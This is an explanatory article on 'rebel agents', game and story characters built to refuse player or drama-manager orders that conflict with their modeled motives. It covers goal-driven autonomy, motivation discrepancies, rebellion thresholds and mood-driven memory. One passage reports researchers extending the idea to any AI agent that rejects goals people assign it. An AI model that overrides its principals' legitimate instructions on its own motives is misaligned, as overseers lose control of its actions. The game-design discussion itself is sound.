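# Game and story characters that refuse orders conflicting with their motives

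## Story characters, their goals and the reason to let them refuse

In some role-playing games, the player gives orders to a companion character controlled by the program. Suppose the designers have made this companion honest, and the player orders it to steal a bag of gold. The program can simply carry out the order, but then the companion's honesty has no effect on its behavior. A writer who foresaw the order could script a protest, but it would work only for that theft. The designers can instead give the companion its own motives, including honesty, and have the program check every order against them. The companion then refuses orders that conflict with its motives. Since 2014, researchers have used the term "rebel agent" for a character that can refuse a goal or plan because of its own motivation. A compliant agent considers only its orders and pursues whatever anyone tells it to.

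The idea of a character who refuses orders is older than the research. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) traces the theft example to the 1978 rulebook *Advanced Dungeons & Dragons*, which gave characters an "alignment" such as good or evil. A character of good alignment may refuse an order to steal. A human referee can decide whether the character refuses in a tabletop game, but a computer game needs a procedure to decide this.

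The companion is a non-player character (NPC), a character that the program controls in a game or interactive story. An interactive narrative is a story that an author and a player shape together. *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha, 2019) describes it as a balance between the arc the author has defined and the user's actions. Many systems leave that balance to a drama manager, a program that steers the story on the author's behalf. According to *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1999), a drama manager has access to everything that happens in the simulated world and can change the physical world, add or remove characters, or induce a character to act in a certain way. An NPC can therefore receive orders from both the player and the drama manager. For example, the player may tell the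 companion to steal the gold, or the drama manager may do so because the plot requires a theft before the second act.

A goal is a state of the world that a character is trying to bring about, and a plan is a sequence of actions meant to achieve it. If the goal is to have the gold, the plan might be to wait for nightfall, pick the lock and lift the bag. Motivation means the lasting concerns that the designers have modelled the character as having, which persist as goals and plans change. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, uses an example from the film *The Force Awakens*. The stormtrooper FN-2187, later "Finn", witnesses a horrific event, rebels against his superiors and changes sides. Aha's point is that Finn's objectives change, not just his plans. One can add that the scene makes sense to an audience only if Finn's motivation already conflicted with his orders.

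### Believability

Work on game characters that can disobey the player started from an idea in the arts, that characters should be believable. Joseph Bates, of the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University, explained this idea to computer scientists in a 1994 article, *The role of emotion in believable agents*. He called a character believable if it "provides the illusion of life" and so lets the audience suspend its disbelief, even if the character is not honest or reliable. Bates drew on the work of the Disney animators, whose standard reference book describes drawings that "appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition". He learned from them that a believable character must above all show emotion, clearly and at the right moment.

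A character can be believable without being realistic, as Mateas illustrates with Bugs Bunny. Its intelligence doesn't matter much either, as long as it does everything in its own style. The only test of success is whether the audience finds the character convincing, whereas most AI research counts problems solved. An NPC that turns down a profitable theft may therefore be very successful as a character, even though it does badly by the usual measure.

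The Oz group drew on the writings of animators and dramatists to list what makes a character believable. The list includes personality, emotion, change over time, social relationships and self-motivation, which means that characters have their own drives and desires and pursue them whether or not anyone is interacting with them. Self-motivation gives a reason to let characters refuse orders, though Mateas does not draw that conclusion himself. Suppose a companion gives to beggars and returns a lost ring while the player is elsewhere, but robs a widow as soon as the player clicks on her purse. A player who discovers that any order overrides the companion's drives will reasonably conclude that it has no mind of its own.

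Game characters fail in this way whenever the player leaves the expected path. *Cognitive Intervention and Reconciliation*, an article on NPCs in single-player role-playing games, gives the example of a pizza shop owner in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. His behavior is acceptable when the player orders and pays for a pizza, but not when the player accosts him. More scripted lines would cover more situations, but a writer has to foresee each one.

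Obedience is also a trait, so a devoted squire who carries out a cruel order may be entirely in character, especially if he visibly hates doing it. A believable character's behaviour follows from their personality, so they should refuse only when that personality would lead them to. Characters should also differ in how they refuse. *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama* (Reilly, 1994) describes a system from the same period that puts a layer between an emotion and the behaviour it leads to, so that anger makes one character aggressive and another withdrawn. Similarly, two honest companions could refuse to take part in the same theft, one with a lecture and the other by hanging back at the door.

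Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, compare the refusing character to an actor. They suggest that an AI actor could rebel against its drama manager, just as a human actor might argue with the director about a character's arc. In one of their scenarios, a student in a high-school film project disputes how she should deliver her lines, and they classify her protest as serving believability. Such disagreement need not be hostile, since actor and director both want a good film. Aha and Coman expect a rebel agent to cooperate with whoever gives the orders, to share some or all of their goals, and to object only occasionally.

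The comparison is also less exact because an actor argues from outside the role, as a person with views about the part, and the audience never hears the argument. A companion refuses its player inside the story, and the player is the only audience. A refusal addressed to the player can therefore itself show the companion's character, while one addressed to the drama manager improves the story only if what happens instead suits the character better.

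### Goal-driven autonomy

To refuse, a character must at least be able to drop a goal, and standard automated planning does not allow this. A planner receives a starting state, a goal and a model of the available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Aha notes that in this classical setting, nothing monitors the plan as it runs and the agent cannot change the goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presented a framework that lifts both restrictions. In goal-driven autonomy (GDA), the planner produces a plan, which is a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ, and a list of expectations x₁, …, xₙ, where each expectation describes the state that should hold after the matching action. While the plan runs, the agent goes through four steps.

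Take a companion whose goal is to fetch a key from a mill across the river. Its plan is to walk to the bridge, cross it, enter the mill and pick up the key.

1. *Detect a discrepancy.* The agent compares what it observes after each action with what it expected. After the second action it should be standing on the far bank. It is still on the near one, and the bridge is gone. A discrepancy, in ordinary GDA, is a difference of this kind between the expected and the observed state.
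2. *Explain it.* The agent looks for a cause. A flood could have carried the bridge away, but the stumps of the posts are charred, so the agent settles on the hypothesis that raiders burned it.
3. *Form a goal.* From the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state the agent generates a new goal, in this case to warn the village. Had it blamed the flood, there would be nobody to warn.
4. *Select among goals.* The agent now has two goals pending, the key and the warning. It decides which to pursue first and hands that one to the planner, and the cycle starts over.

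Looking for a ford further upstream would have been a new plan for the old goal. Many planners that monitor their own progress can replan in this way. A GDA agent can also consider whether the old goal is still the right one to pursue. Its designers do not have to specify in advance which goal suits every situation it could meet. Aha argues that if they could, the agent would only need to look up its goal. They cannot do so for a game in which the player can order almost anything, for example.

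Agents of this kind work in demanding games. Molineaux and colleagues tested theirs, ARTUE, in a Navy training simulation and found that every component contributed to its performance. In *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft*, Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2010) built a GDA agent for the strategy game. The agent won 73% of its games against the built-in AI and outranked 48% of the human players on a competitive server.

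Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga describe a simulated driver that comes closer to refusal, in *Goal Reasoning*, a workshop collection edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013). The driver has an assigned route and standing safety goals in the background. On a patch of ice, the car no longer responds to the wheel the way the driver's model predicts. With the monitoring layer off, the driver turns the wheel harder to stay on its route and crashes into the building on the corner. With the layer on, the safety goals override the route for a few seconds, and the driver steers in the direction of the slide and brakes. It misses its turn, stops unharmed and computes a new route to its destination. The next time it meets ice, it goes around.

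In ordinary goal-driven autonomy (GDA), a character reconsiders its goals only when the world fails to match its predictions. This would not stop an honest companion from carrying out a theft that goes as planned. If the lock opens, the guard stays asleep and the gold is where the player said it would be, the GDA cycle finds no discrepancy and the companion takes the gold. In 2014, Coman and Muñoz-Avila added a second kind of trigger, the motivation discrepancy, which is a conflict between the character's motivation and what it is doing or seeing.

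### Case-based reasoning

GDA fixes the order of the steps but not how an agent performs them. For instance, it does not specify where the expectations come from or how seeing a burned bridge leads an agent to adopt the goal of warning a village. A designer can write rules for this by hand, but that takes a lot of knowledge about the particular game. The first rebel agents instead drew on case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar one in memory and reusing its solution.

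The usual account has four steps, which are easy to confuse with the four steps of GDA. The agent *retrieves* the stored case most like the present situation. It *reuses* the solution in that case, adapting it where the situations differ. It *revises* the solution if the result turns out badly, and it *retains* the experience as a new case. Suppose the companion once found a ferry burned and warned the nearest farm. At the bridge it retrieves that episode and substitutes the village for the farm. If it finds that the villagers have already fled, it revises the solution, perhaps to following them, and stores the revised version.

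A GDA agent can use stored cases for two parts of its cycle, detecting discrepancies and forming new goals. The agent in *Case-Based Learning in Goal-Driven Autonomy Agents for Real-Time Strategy Combat Tasks*, by Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, has a set of cases for each. The first set records the state to expect after an action, and the second records which goal to pursue next when the actual state differs. In *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, the same researchers explain that designers must otherwise tell GDA agents what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it, whereas their algorithm learns both.

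Remembered episodes can also help give characters distinct personalities. Two companions can run the same program and differ only in what they remember, so that one balks at a place the other walks straight into. The weakness is in how the agent judges similarity between past and present situations. A burned bridge and a flooded one look much alike from the near bank, and an agent that retrieves the wrong episode will respond in a way that suits a different situation.

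### From 2014 to 2026

Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila coined the term "rebel agents" in a paper for a 2014 workshop on case-based agents. They wanted NPCs to behave more sensibly when a player commands them, and described goal-driven autonomy (GDA) agents that check goals, plans and observed states against a motivation.

Coman, Kellen Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila then proposed two designs in 2015 for eBotworks, a platform for simulated robots that take commands by chat. The first, from May, let emotion influence what the agent perceives. The second, *Case-based Local and Global Percept Processing for Rebel Agents*, gave the agent a memory of cases, each pairing something it had perceived with an emotion. These were plans for a prototype. Until then, eBotworks had been used for tasks such as finding a path and avoiding obstacles, not for creating believable characters.

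In 2017 Aha and Coman extended the idea beyond story characters. They defined a rebel agent as any AI agent that can object to or reject goals and courses of action that people or other agents assign to it, or challenge their behavior. They listed five motives for building one, beginning with ethics and safety. The list also included believability, which had been the main motive until then.

Amos-Binks and colleagues brought rebel agents back to narrative in 2019. They complained that the concept still lacked working computational models, and defined three kinds of rebellious plot turn (betrayal, revenge and justice) in terms of the characters' plans and intentions.

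The most recent step is a planning algorithm that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues published in February 2026. It builds on hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until only single actions remain. Before each action, the algorithm checks built-in directives, which are rules about states of the world the agent must not enter. Earlier rebel agents responded to a conflict by forming a new goal. The adaptive version of the new algorithm first looks for another way to reach the player's goal and gives up only if there is none. The paper uses the honest companion who will not steal as an illustration. The researchers ran the algorithm with a different character, a coward who collects gold and will not share a square with a monster, and a simulated player gave the orders.

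## How a character detects that an order conflicts with its motives

After each action, a goal-driven autonomy (GDA) agent compares the state it observes with the state its planner predicted, and any difference is an ordinary discrepancy. Coman and Muñoz-Avila's 2014 framework adds a second comparison, between the character's motivation and its goal, its plan and the observed state. A conflict between the motivation and any of these is a motivation discrepancy.

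Either kind can occur without the other. The burned bridge contradicts the companion's prediction but not its honesty, while a theft that goes as planned violates only its honesty. The two checks also need different information. A planner can work out the expected states from its model of what each action does, but a person has to supply what the character cares about.

Amos-Binks and colleagues, who summarized the framework in 2019, list three forms of motivation discrepancy:

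- *Motivation against current plan.* The character has no objection to the goal but objects to something it would have to do on the way.
- *Motivation against observed state.* The character sees something that its motives tell against, which may or may not have anything to do with its orders.
- *Motivation against current goal.* The character objects to the very thing it is supposed to bring about.

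A program can run these checks on a goal as soon as the order arrives, on a plan once the planner returns it, and on the state of the world after every action. It should test the goal more than once. Amos-Binks and colleagues point out that motivations change, so a character may come to object to a goal it accepted earlier, even if the order and the world have stayed the same.

The framework also adds to older work on intentions. On a standard view, taken from Cohen and Levesque, an agent should drop a goal only when it has achieved it or believes that it cannot. An honest companion standing in front of an unguarded bag of gold meets neither condition, so on this view it should carry on. A motivation discrepancy gives it a reason to stop even though the goal is well within reach. Discrepancies can also help an agent decide when to reconsider a goal. Observations arrive all the time and reconsidering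 takes a lot of computation, so an agent cannot rethink everything after each one. A conflict with its motives is a sensible signal to reconsider, provided that testing for a conflict takes much less computation than reconsidering the goal.

The character does not have to run every check itself. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that in the 2014 work, a drama manager assesses whether the player's commands conflict with the character's motivation, while the agent checks the results of planning. But if the drama manager uses its full view of the simulated world, a character may refuse an order because of a fact it has never learned, and the player would have no way to make sense of the refusal.

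### A lawful good knight and an amulet

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate the framework with a "lawful good" character whom a player orders to steal an item. The label comes from *Dungeons & Dragons*, where, roughly, a lawful character respects laws and keeps promises, and a good one cares about the welfare of others. The example can show all three forms of conflict if the player names only the item and leaves the method to the character. Suppose the character is a knight and the player tells her to get a merchant's amulet.

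The knight first considers the goal, which is a state of the world in which she has the amulet. Many people own amulets lawfully, and as far as she knows, nobody will suffer if she has this one, so she accepts the order.

Her planner then looks for the shortest way to achieve the goal and returns four actions: walk to the merchant's house at night, pick the lock, open the cabinet, and take the amulet. The plan would probably work, but it involves burglary, which conflicts with her motivation. An ordinary GDA agent would not detect a problem yet, because no action has had an unexpected result. The knight rules out burglary and calls the planner again. It returns a longer plan, in which she visits the shop by day and buys the amulet with the party's gold. This plan doesn't conflict with her motivation, so she sets out.

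The knight finds the shop's cabinet empty. The merchant's daughter is lying in the back room with a fever, wearing the amulet. This is an ordinary discrepancy, because the knight expected the amulet to be in the cabinet. An agent without motives would explain the discrepancy (the girl has the amulet) and revise its plan, perhaps by taking the amulet from her neck while she sleeps. The knight also has a motivation discrepancy, because a good character objects to a child's suffering whatever the orders are. The knight could still try to buy the amulet after sending for a doctor.

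Then the merchant tells her that the doctors have given up and only the amulet is keeping his daughter alive. Now the goal itself conflicts with the knight's motivation, because getting the amulet, even at a fair price, would take it away from the girl. She would have to refuse it even if the merchant, afraid of the player, offered it as a gift.

Asking whether the knight would accept the amulet as a gift also helps with a case that is easy to misclassify. Suppose the girl is healthy and the merchant refuses to sell. Every plan the knight can find now involves theft, so she has to give up, as she did for the sick girl. But she would gladly accept the amulet as a gift, so her objection is still to the available plans. If the merchant later changes his mind, she can take up the order again without any change in her motives.

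A designer could have the knight explain these refusals differently. Aha and Coman observe that rebellion usually stems from a difference between what the agent knows and what the person giving the orders knows, and they count the agent's motivation and memories as part of its knowledge. With the sick girl, the knight may have seen something that the player has not. If she reports it, the player may well withdraw the order. A player who has explicitly demanded a burglary already knows the relevant facts, so the knight can only say what she is unwilling to do.

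Amos-Binks and colleagues describe a hotel robot whose job is to fetch luggage. When someone who is trying to steal from the guests asks it to fetch a suitcase, the robot refuses. A program that ignored who was asking would not detect anything suspicious in the goal of delivering a suitcase or the usual way of doing it.

### Intensity and the rebellion threshold

Coman and colleagues made the character's response depend on how intense the conflict seems to it, because a character that refused at the slightest conflict would be tiresome to play with. If the conflict is intense enough, the character may form a new goal that protects its motivation. Otherwise it keeps following the order. They call the level at which it stops complying a rebellion threshold, but do not give a value for it.

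Each character estimates the intensity for itself, so the same burglary can have a high intensity for one character and almost none for another. In the 2015 design, the estimate also depends on the character's memories and current mood.

Aha and Coman wrote such a rule as a line of code, `if (discontent > 5) rebel();`. They offered it as one possible trigger for rebellion, but did not recommend it or say what the 5 measures. The rule might apply to the knight as follows, using invented intensities on a scale from 0 to 10.

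| What the knight compares with her motives | Intensity | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: have the amulet | 0 | Accepts the order |
| Plan: break in and take it | 8 | Rejects the plan |
| Plan: buy it | 1 | Sets out for the shop |
| Observed state: the merchant's daughter has a fever | 4 | Continues, but is troubled |
| Goal, now that she knows the amulet keeps the girl alive | 9 | Gives up the order and warns the merchant that someone wants the amulet |

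Warning the merchant is the kind of new goal Coman and colleagues have in mind. It protects what the knight cares about, but it may annoy the player more than a plain refusal would. In GDA terms, the conflict led her to form this goal, and she must still choose between it and the player's.

The sight of the sick girl does not reach the threshold, so the knight continues with her task, but she need not look content. Aha and Coman describe a stage before rebellion in which the agent observes and assesses events, and they suggest that its progress toward rebellion may show in its behavior. The knight could ask how long the girl has been ill, or haggle half-heartedly. A player who notices this will be less surprised when she refuses a minute later. If the program shows nothing until the threshold, she will seem to change suddenly from willing to defiant between 5 and 6.

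The rule also doesn't specify whether conflicts add up. Coman and colleagues write about the intensity of a particular incongruity, but a variable called "discontent" could also hold a running total. Suppose the player gives three shabby orders in a row and the knight rates each at 3. If the program keeps a total, she refuses the second order because the total has reached 6. People in stories often behave this way, but the player may think she is overreacting to a small request. If the program judges every order separately, she complies with all three, and a patient player can get her to do almost anything by dividing it into small enough pieces. She might agree to see whether the back door is locked, then to open it "for some air", then to look in the cabinet.

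Aha and Coman also consider triggers other than a threshold. A single event could be enough to make an agent refuse, whatever its total discontent. An agent could also check a set of conditions, as in a process that Briggs and Scheutz proposed for robots. The robot's grounds for refusing include having no obligation to do the task, having other goals that take priority, and being forbidden by safety or ethical rules. A list of conditions is more useful for writing dialogue than a discontent score of 7, because the character can give the failed condition as her reason for refusing.

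Aha and Coman also separate the factors that motivate a rebellion from those that help decide whether and how to carry it out. Research on human protest suggests that one deciding factor is whether the protester expects the protest to work. The knight's motive is her concern for the girl, but if she expects the player to send a less scrupulous companion as soon as she refuses, she may do better to keep quiet and move the girl to safety. A threshold based only on discontent would have her refuse whether or not she expected a replacement, since her discontent is the same either way.

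### Present conflicts and predicted ones

An agent can respond to a conflict that already exists or to one it expects. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues define both cases for built-in directives. They treat a directive as a function δ that returns true for any state *s* that the directive forbids. If δ(*s*) is true for the present state, the agent has an immediate discrepancy.

To look ahead, the agent takes the next *n* actions of its plan, πₙ = (a₁, …, aₙ), and calculates the state they should lead to, πₙ(*s*). It does this one action at a time:

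π₁(*s*) = a₁(*s*), and πₙ(*s*) = aₙ(πₙ₋₁(*s*)) for *n* > 1.

If δ(πₙ(*s*)) is true, the agent has a projected discrepancy. This means it will do something wrong if it carries on and the world behaves as predicted, but it has not done so yet.

The knight's behavior depends heavily on how far ahead she looks. Suppose she has a directive against possessing stolen goods and starts the four-step burglary. If she tests only the present state, she notices the conflict once the amulet is in her hand. If she looks one action ahead, she notices it just before taking the amulet, when she has already picked the lock and is standing at the open cabinet in someone else's house. Noticing this late might suit a comedy, but a lawful good knight should refuse before she leaves home, which requires looking all four actions ahead.

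The algorithm of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues checks the current state and then the state after the next action. One step is enough for their cowardly gold collector, who only has to avoid entering a square with a monster in it, because monsters never appear in the character's own square. The researchers say that an agent will need to look further ahead where it may be unable to go back, and they leave this to future work. Most orders with a moral side seem to be of this kind. For example, the knight cannot undo picking the lock, even though she can walk home afterwards.

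Looking further ahead does not catch every conflict, because the predictions are only as good as the character's model of the world. In the knight's model, the amulet was in the cabinet and there was no sick child in the house, so she could have checked every step of the purchase without finding a conflict. However carefully she examined the plan, she therefore has to keep checking what she observes against her motives. Predictions can also be too pessimistic. A knight who expects to have to kill a guard may refuse an errand on which the guard would have been asleep.

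Aha and Coman mention a less calculating kind of prediction, in which the agent feels hope or fear about possible future states. A frightened character could then refuse to open a cellar door because of what might be behind it. The refusal is hardly less believable if the cellar turns out to be empty. Frequent false alarms would make a safety system a nuisance, but in a character they can be part of its personality.

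### What the program can recognize as a conflict

These checks can detect a conflict only if the motive is represented in the program. Writing "lawful good" on the knight's character sheet isn't enough, because in many games picking up an amulet and picking up a pebble are the same action with a different object. To recognize a theft, the program needs a record of who owns what and a rule about taking things without the owner's consent.

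Even then, the knight has only that rule, not a human player's understanding of property. She could borrow the amulet with the merchant's consent and never return it. If the merchant had stolen it from a temple, she might defend his claim to it against the priests. The designers can write more rules for both cases, but this brings back much of the scripting work that a motivated character was supposed to save. They still save some work, though less than it first appears, because a rule covers many situations and a scripted line covers only one.

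Rules that test only states can also miss how a character achieved a goal. The knight has the amulet whether she stole it or bought it. She has less money if she bought it, but a directive that tests only who has the amulet cannot distinguish the two cases. The program must either judge the actions in the plan or store their history in the state, for instance by marking the amulet as stolen. The 2014 framework compares motivation with the plan directly, so it can accommodate objections to the means themselves. The directives of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues can express the same objections only if the designers include the necessary facts in the state description.

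Those directives are also simple in that each is either violated or not, and the agent does not reason about why it has them. When a situation triggers two at once, the current algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Suppose a knight has one directive against holding stolen goods and another against leaving a sick child without treatment, and she has just taken medicine from a locked pharmacy to save a child. She would attend to one directive or the other by chance. With intensities, she could compare the two conflicts and act on the more serious one. But the designers would then have to rate theft and a child's illness on the same scale, and the character may meet hundreds of such pairs.

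The threshold has the same weakness, since somebody has to choose it. If the knight's intensities stay the same and her threshold drops from 5 to 3, she abandons the errand at the first sight of the sick girl. At 8 she burgles the house, because her objection no longer exceeds the threshold. At 10 she would never refuse, and the player could not tell her from a compliant agent. A designer could get similar results by changing the intensities instead, so a complaint that she refuses too often does not reveal which number is wrong. The early papers give little help in choosing. The 2015 design was an untested proposal, and Aha and Coman gave the 5 as part of a question.

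Detecting a conflict correctly does not settle how the character should respond. When only the plan conflicts with the character's motives, looking for another plan first, as the adaptive agent of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues does, is usually better than forming a new goal. In the example, the player asked for an amulet, and the knight's own planner chose burglary as the way to get it. If the knight had refused the whole errand because burglary is wrong, she would have been blaming the player for a method the player never mentioned.

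If the player has named the method, a character that follows a different plan is less clearly obeying. For example, a knight told to steal an amulet might buy it instead. The player would get the amulet but lose two hundred gold pieces they were saving for a horse.

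## How emotional memories give a character its motives

The knight's designers wrote her concern for the merchant's daughter into the program, along with numbers for how strongly she objects to things. A game with forty characters needs forty such sets. To reduce this work, Coman and colleagues proposed, in the second of their 2015 designs, giving a character memories of things it has perceived, each with an emotion attached. A character with a painful memory of a certain box may then turn back when it sees something similar, even though nobody has written a rule about boxes.

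Coman and colleagues planned to build this character in eBotworks, the simulator whose robots take commands by chat. By default, these robots perceive everything around them accurately, so two in the same spot see the same things. The team wanted to add filters between the simulated world and the robot, so that what it notices depends on its past and its mood. They borrowed the filters from psychology, but only to make the robot's behavior look believable from outside. Their paper works through three scenarios but reports no experiment.

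The remembered percept, or thing perceived, can be a whole street, a single object or a few things on a table. The emotion can be one word, such as "joy", or a mixture of several emotions at different strengths. When the bot perceives a new scene, it searches its memory for a similar percept. If it finds one, the stored emotion changes the bot's mood, and a bad enough mood takes the bot past the rebellion threshold.

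### Places that bring back memories

Psychologists use the word "ecphory" for a cue bringing back a stored memory. In location ecphory, the cue is a place. Coman and colleagues took this idea from *I've Been Here Before! Location and Appraisal in Memory Retrieval* (2011) by Gomes, Martinho and Paiva, who had already built it into a game. The player controls a captain and gives orders to small creatures called meemos, which have to reach the exit of each level unhurt.

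A meemo recalls an event when it comes within a set distance of where the event happened, which is two meters in the researchers' example. At least 20 seconds must also have passed since the event or since the meemo last recalled it. Without this delay, a meemo standing next to a trap would relive the same accident at every tick of the program's clock.

The program then evaluates the remembered event again, using the same rules it applies to new events. These rules score, from −10 to 10, how much an event helps or hinders the meemo's own goals and how much it helps or hinders someone else's. If both scores are negative, the meemo feels pity, which starts at the average size of the two scores. For example, if a meemo watches a friend fall into a deadly trap and the scores are −6 and −10, its pity starts at 8. When it passes the trap again, the program multiplies this by a number below 1, because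 remembering something is usually milder than living through it. If the number is 0.5, the pity starts at 4. The meemo looks sad, a thought balloon shows that it is remembering something, and it chooses a path that avoids places where bad things happened. These memories can change the meemo's route, but they don't make it refuse the player's order.

Gomes and colleagues knew that coordinates are a poor substitute for what reminds people of the past. They describe a woman walking past the garden where she had her first kiss. The smell of the flowers, the sight of the mountains and the crunch of the ground under her feet remind her of it. If a parking lot replaced the garden and a shopping mall hid the mountains, nothing there would remind her of the kiss, though the coordinates would be the same. A meemo would still remember the kiss in the parking lot, and it would feel nothing in an almost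 identical garden across town. The researchers accepted this because nearly every game character has a position, while very few have a sense of smell.

The researchers showed 96 people a story on video to test whether such memories make a character more believable. One meemo sees another die in a trap and later walks past the same trap. The second time, the survivor looks sad in one version, neutral in another and happy in a third, as it might if the program chose its expressions at random. People rated the sad meemo significantly higher than the neutral one for coherence, awareness, change with experience and how understandable its behavior was. It scored significantly higher than the happy meemo only for coherence. Perhaps any emotion at the trap is enough to suggest that the meemo remembers something. Viewers still cared which emotion it showed, and some called the happy meemo "mean" or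 even "sadistic".

Coman and colleagues wanted to replace the coordinates with the look of the place. A bot would then recall the memory wherever it saw something similar, but not at the old spot if that spot had changed beyond recognition. Comparing two scenes is harder than measuring the distance between two positions, because the program has to identify which features of the scenes matter. Coman and colleagues turned to case-based reasoning because researchers in that field had worked for years on measuring similarity between complicated things, such as plans and graphs.

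### How the bot stores a scene

In 1977, the psychologist David Navon described a visual scene as a hierarchy. A street scene might contain a café terrace, which contains a table with a cup on it. Coman and colleagues use the same structure for their cases. A memory can attach to any level, so one bot may have a bad memory of the street while another has a bad memory only of the cup.

They warn programmers not to confuse this with the class hierarchies of object-oriented programming. In a class hierarchy, lower levels inherit the attributes of higher ones, so a dachshund has every attribute of a dog. In a scene, higher levels contain the information in lower ones, so the street includes the terrace, the table and the cup.

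The bot may have to compare things from different levels, for example a cup it remembers on its own with a whole terrace in front of it. Coman and colleagues hoped to adapt a method by Ralph Bergmann and Armin Stahl that compares objects at different levels of one class hierarchy. They acknowledge that their own problem is harder, because two scenes can have entirely different hierarchies. As a first step, they suggest treating a scene as a collection of objects and ignoring how the objects relate to each other. This would lose much of what gives a scene its emotion. For example, a table with four chairs around it would be treated the same as a table whose four chairs had been thrown against a wall.

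The level the bot looks at depends on its current mode of perception. In global-first perception, it starts with the overall scene and works down to the details, which it may never reach if it only glances. In local-first perception, it starts with details, which can distract it from the overall scene. Coman and colleagues make global-first the default, and the bot stays in that mode when its mood is neutral or good. A bad mood switches it to local-first.

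### The box and the traffic cones

All three scenarios use the same map. A user has told the bot to go to a certain location, and on the way it passes a box and then a driving course lined with traffic cones. The bot "enjoys" driving through such courses. The scenarios differ only in what the box means to the bot.

In the first scenario the bot has no memory connected with the box. Its mood stays neutral, so it sees the cones globally, as a driving course. Seeing the course cheers it up slightly, and it carries on to its destination. In the second scenario the bot has a happy memory of the box, so its mood is already good when it reaches the cones. It again sees them as a whole course and carries on.

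The third scenario ends in a refusal:

1. The bot sees the box, which has a sad memory attached to it, and its mood turns negative.
2. The negative mood switches its perception from global-first to local-first.
3. The bot comes to the driving course soon afterwards and largely ignores it as a course. It concentrates on the color of the cones, which is close to the color of the box.
4. The color reminds it of something sad in its past, such as a collision.
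5. Its mood gets worse, reaches the rebellion threshold, and the bot refuses to go on.

To carry out the third and fourth steps, the program needs a measure of similarity that changes with the bot's mood. One simple way to do this is to score how alike two scenes are on several features, from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average:

similarity = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Each *s* is the score for one feature, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The weights add up to 1, and the bot uses one set for each way of perceiving. Coman and colleagues give no figures, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the bot is looking at a course of twenty orange cones. It has a sad memory of a single reddish-orange box and a happy memory of driving through a course of blue cones.

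| Feature | Likeness to the sad memory | Likeness to the happy memory | Global-first weight | Local-first weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of scene | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Number of objects | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Shape of the objects | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Color of the objects | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With global-first weights, the similarity between the course and the sad memory is

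0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.15.

With local-first weights it is

0 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.70.

The same calculation for the happy memory gives 0.86 in a neutral mood and 0.42 in a sad one. If the bot recalls the most similar memory, provided the similarity is at least 0.5, the same cones remind a neutral bot of an enjoyable drive and a sad bot of the box.

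The example works only because the cones in the happy memory were blue. If they had been orange too, they would have matched the cones on the course, and the happy memory would score 0.98 in local-first mode. The sad bot would then cheer up when it saw the course. To produce the refusal in the third scenario reliably, the program would need another rule, such as one that makes sad memories easier to recall in a sad mood. Gomes, Paiva and Martinho (2011) modelled something similar in a follow-up to the meemo work. In what they call a downward spiral, repeatedly recalling bad memories makes them more intense for a depressed individual. They also modelled the opposite process, habituation, in which a memory loses force when the individual recalls it in a setting that feels safe. The 2015 design doesn't include anything like habituation, so a bot might keep refusing errands for years because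 of the same box.

The order of events also matters. Suppose the bot in the third scenario comes from the other direction and passes the cones first. It is still in a neutral mood, so it sees them as a driving course and enjoys it. The box then makes it sad, but no second reminder follows, and it may well reach its destination. A long drive between the box and the cones could have the same effect if moods fade with time, as they do in the meemo game. The same bot with the same memories would then obey an order on one route and refuse it on another. This could be believable, since people do sometimes give up after a series of upsets. But the player would have to notice the box as well as the cones, and might easily miss a box by the side of the road.

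The bot's refusal has little to do with the user's request, which didn't mention a box or cones. There may be nothing wrong with the destination. Of the three forms of motivation discrepancy, this one is a conflict with the observed state. The knight in the merchant's back room was also troubled by something she saw, but what she learned there gave her a reason to give up the amulet, while the bot has learned nothing about its errand.

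### Does sadness make people see details?

The design relies on two claims about human perception, the first of which is that people normally take in the whole before the parts. Psychologists often test this with Navon's letter task, in which a large letter is made of many copies of a smaller one. A person might see a large T made of small Ls, or a large L made of small Ts, and has to report as fast as possible whether there is a T or an H. People usually answer faster when the target is the large letter. This result has held up well in recent experiments, so it is reasonable to assume by default that people see the whole first.

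The second claim, that a bad mood shifts attention to details, has held up less well, though Coman and colleagues cited good support for it at the time. In one of their sources, Gasper and Clore's *Attending to the big picture* (2002), people reproduced a drawing from memory. Those in sad moods were less likely than those in happier moods to be guided by an overall idea of what the drawing showed.

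But another of their sources, a 2008 study by Gable and Harmon-Jones, fits the design less well. It found that people's attention was narrower after seeing pictures of desserts than after seeing pictures of rocks. Gable and Harmon-Jones concluded that a strong urge to act narrows attention, whether the feeling behind it is pleasant or unpleasant. Sadness involves little urge to act, so on this theory it should broaden attention, and in 2010 they reported an experiment in which it did. Coman and colleagues mention that strong motivation can make perception local-first, but they leave it out of their scenarios. A bot that badly wants to reach its destination would be an interesting case, because on this theory it should be more likely to notice details such as the color of the cones.

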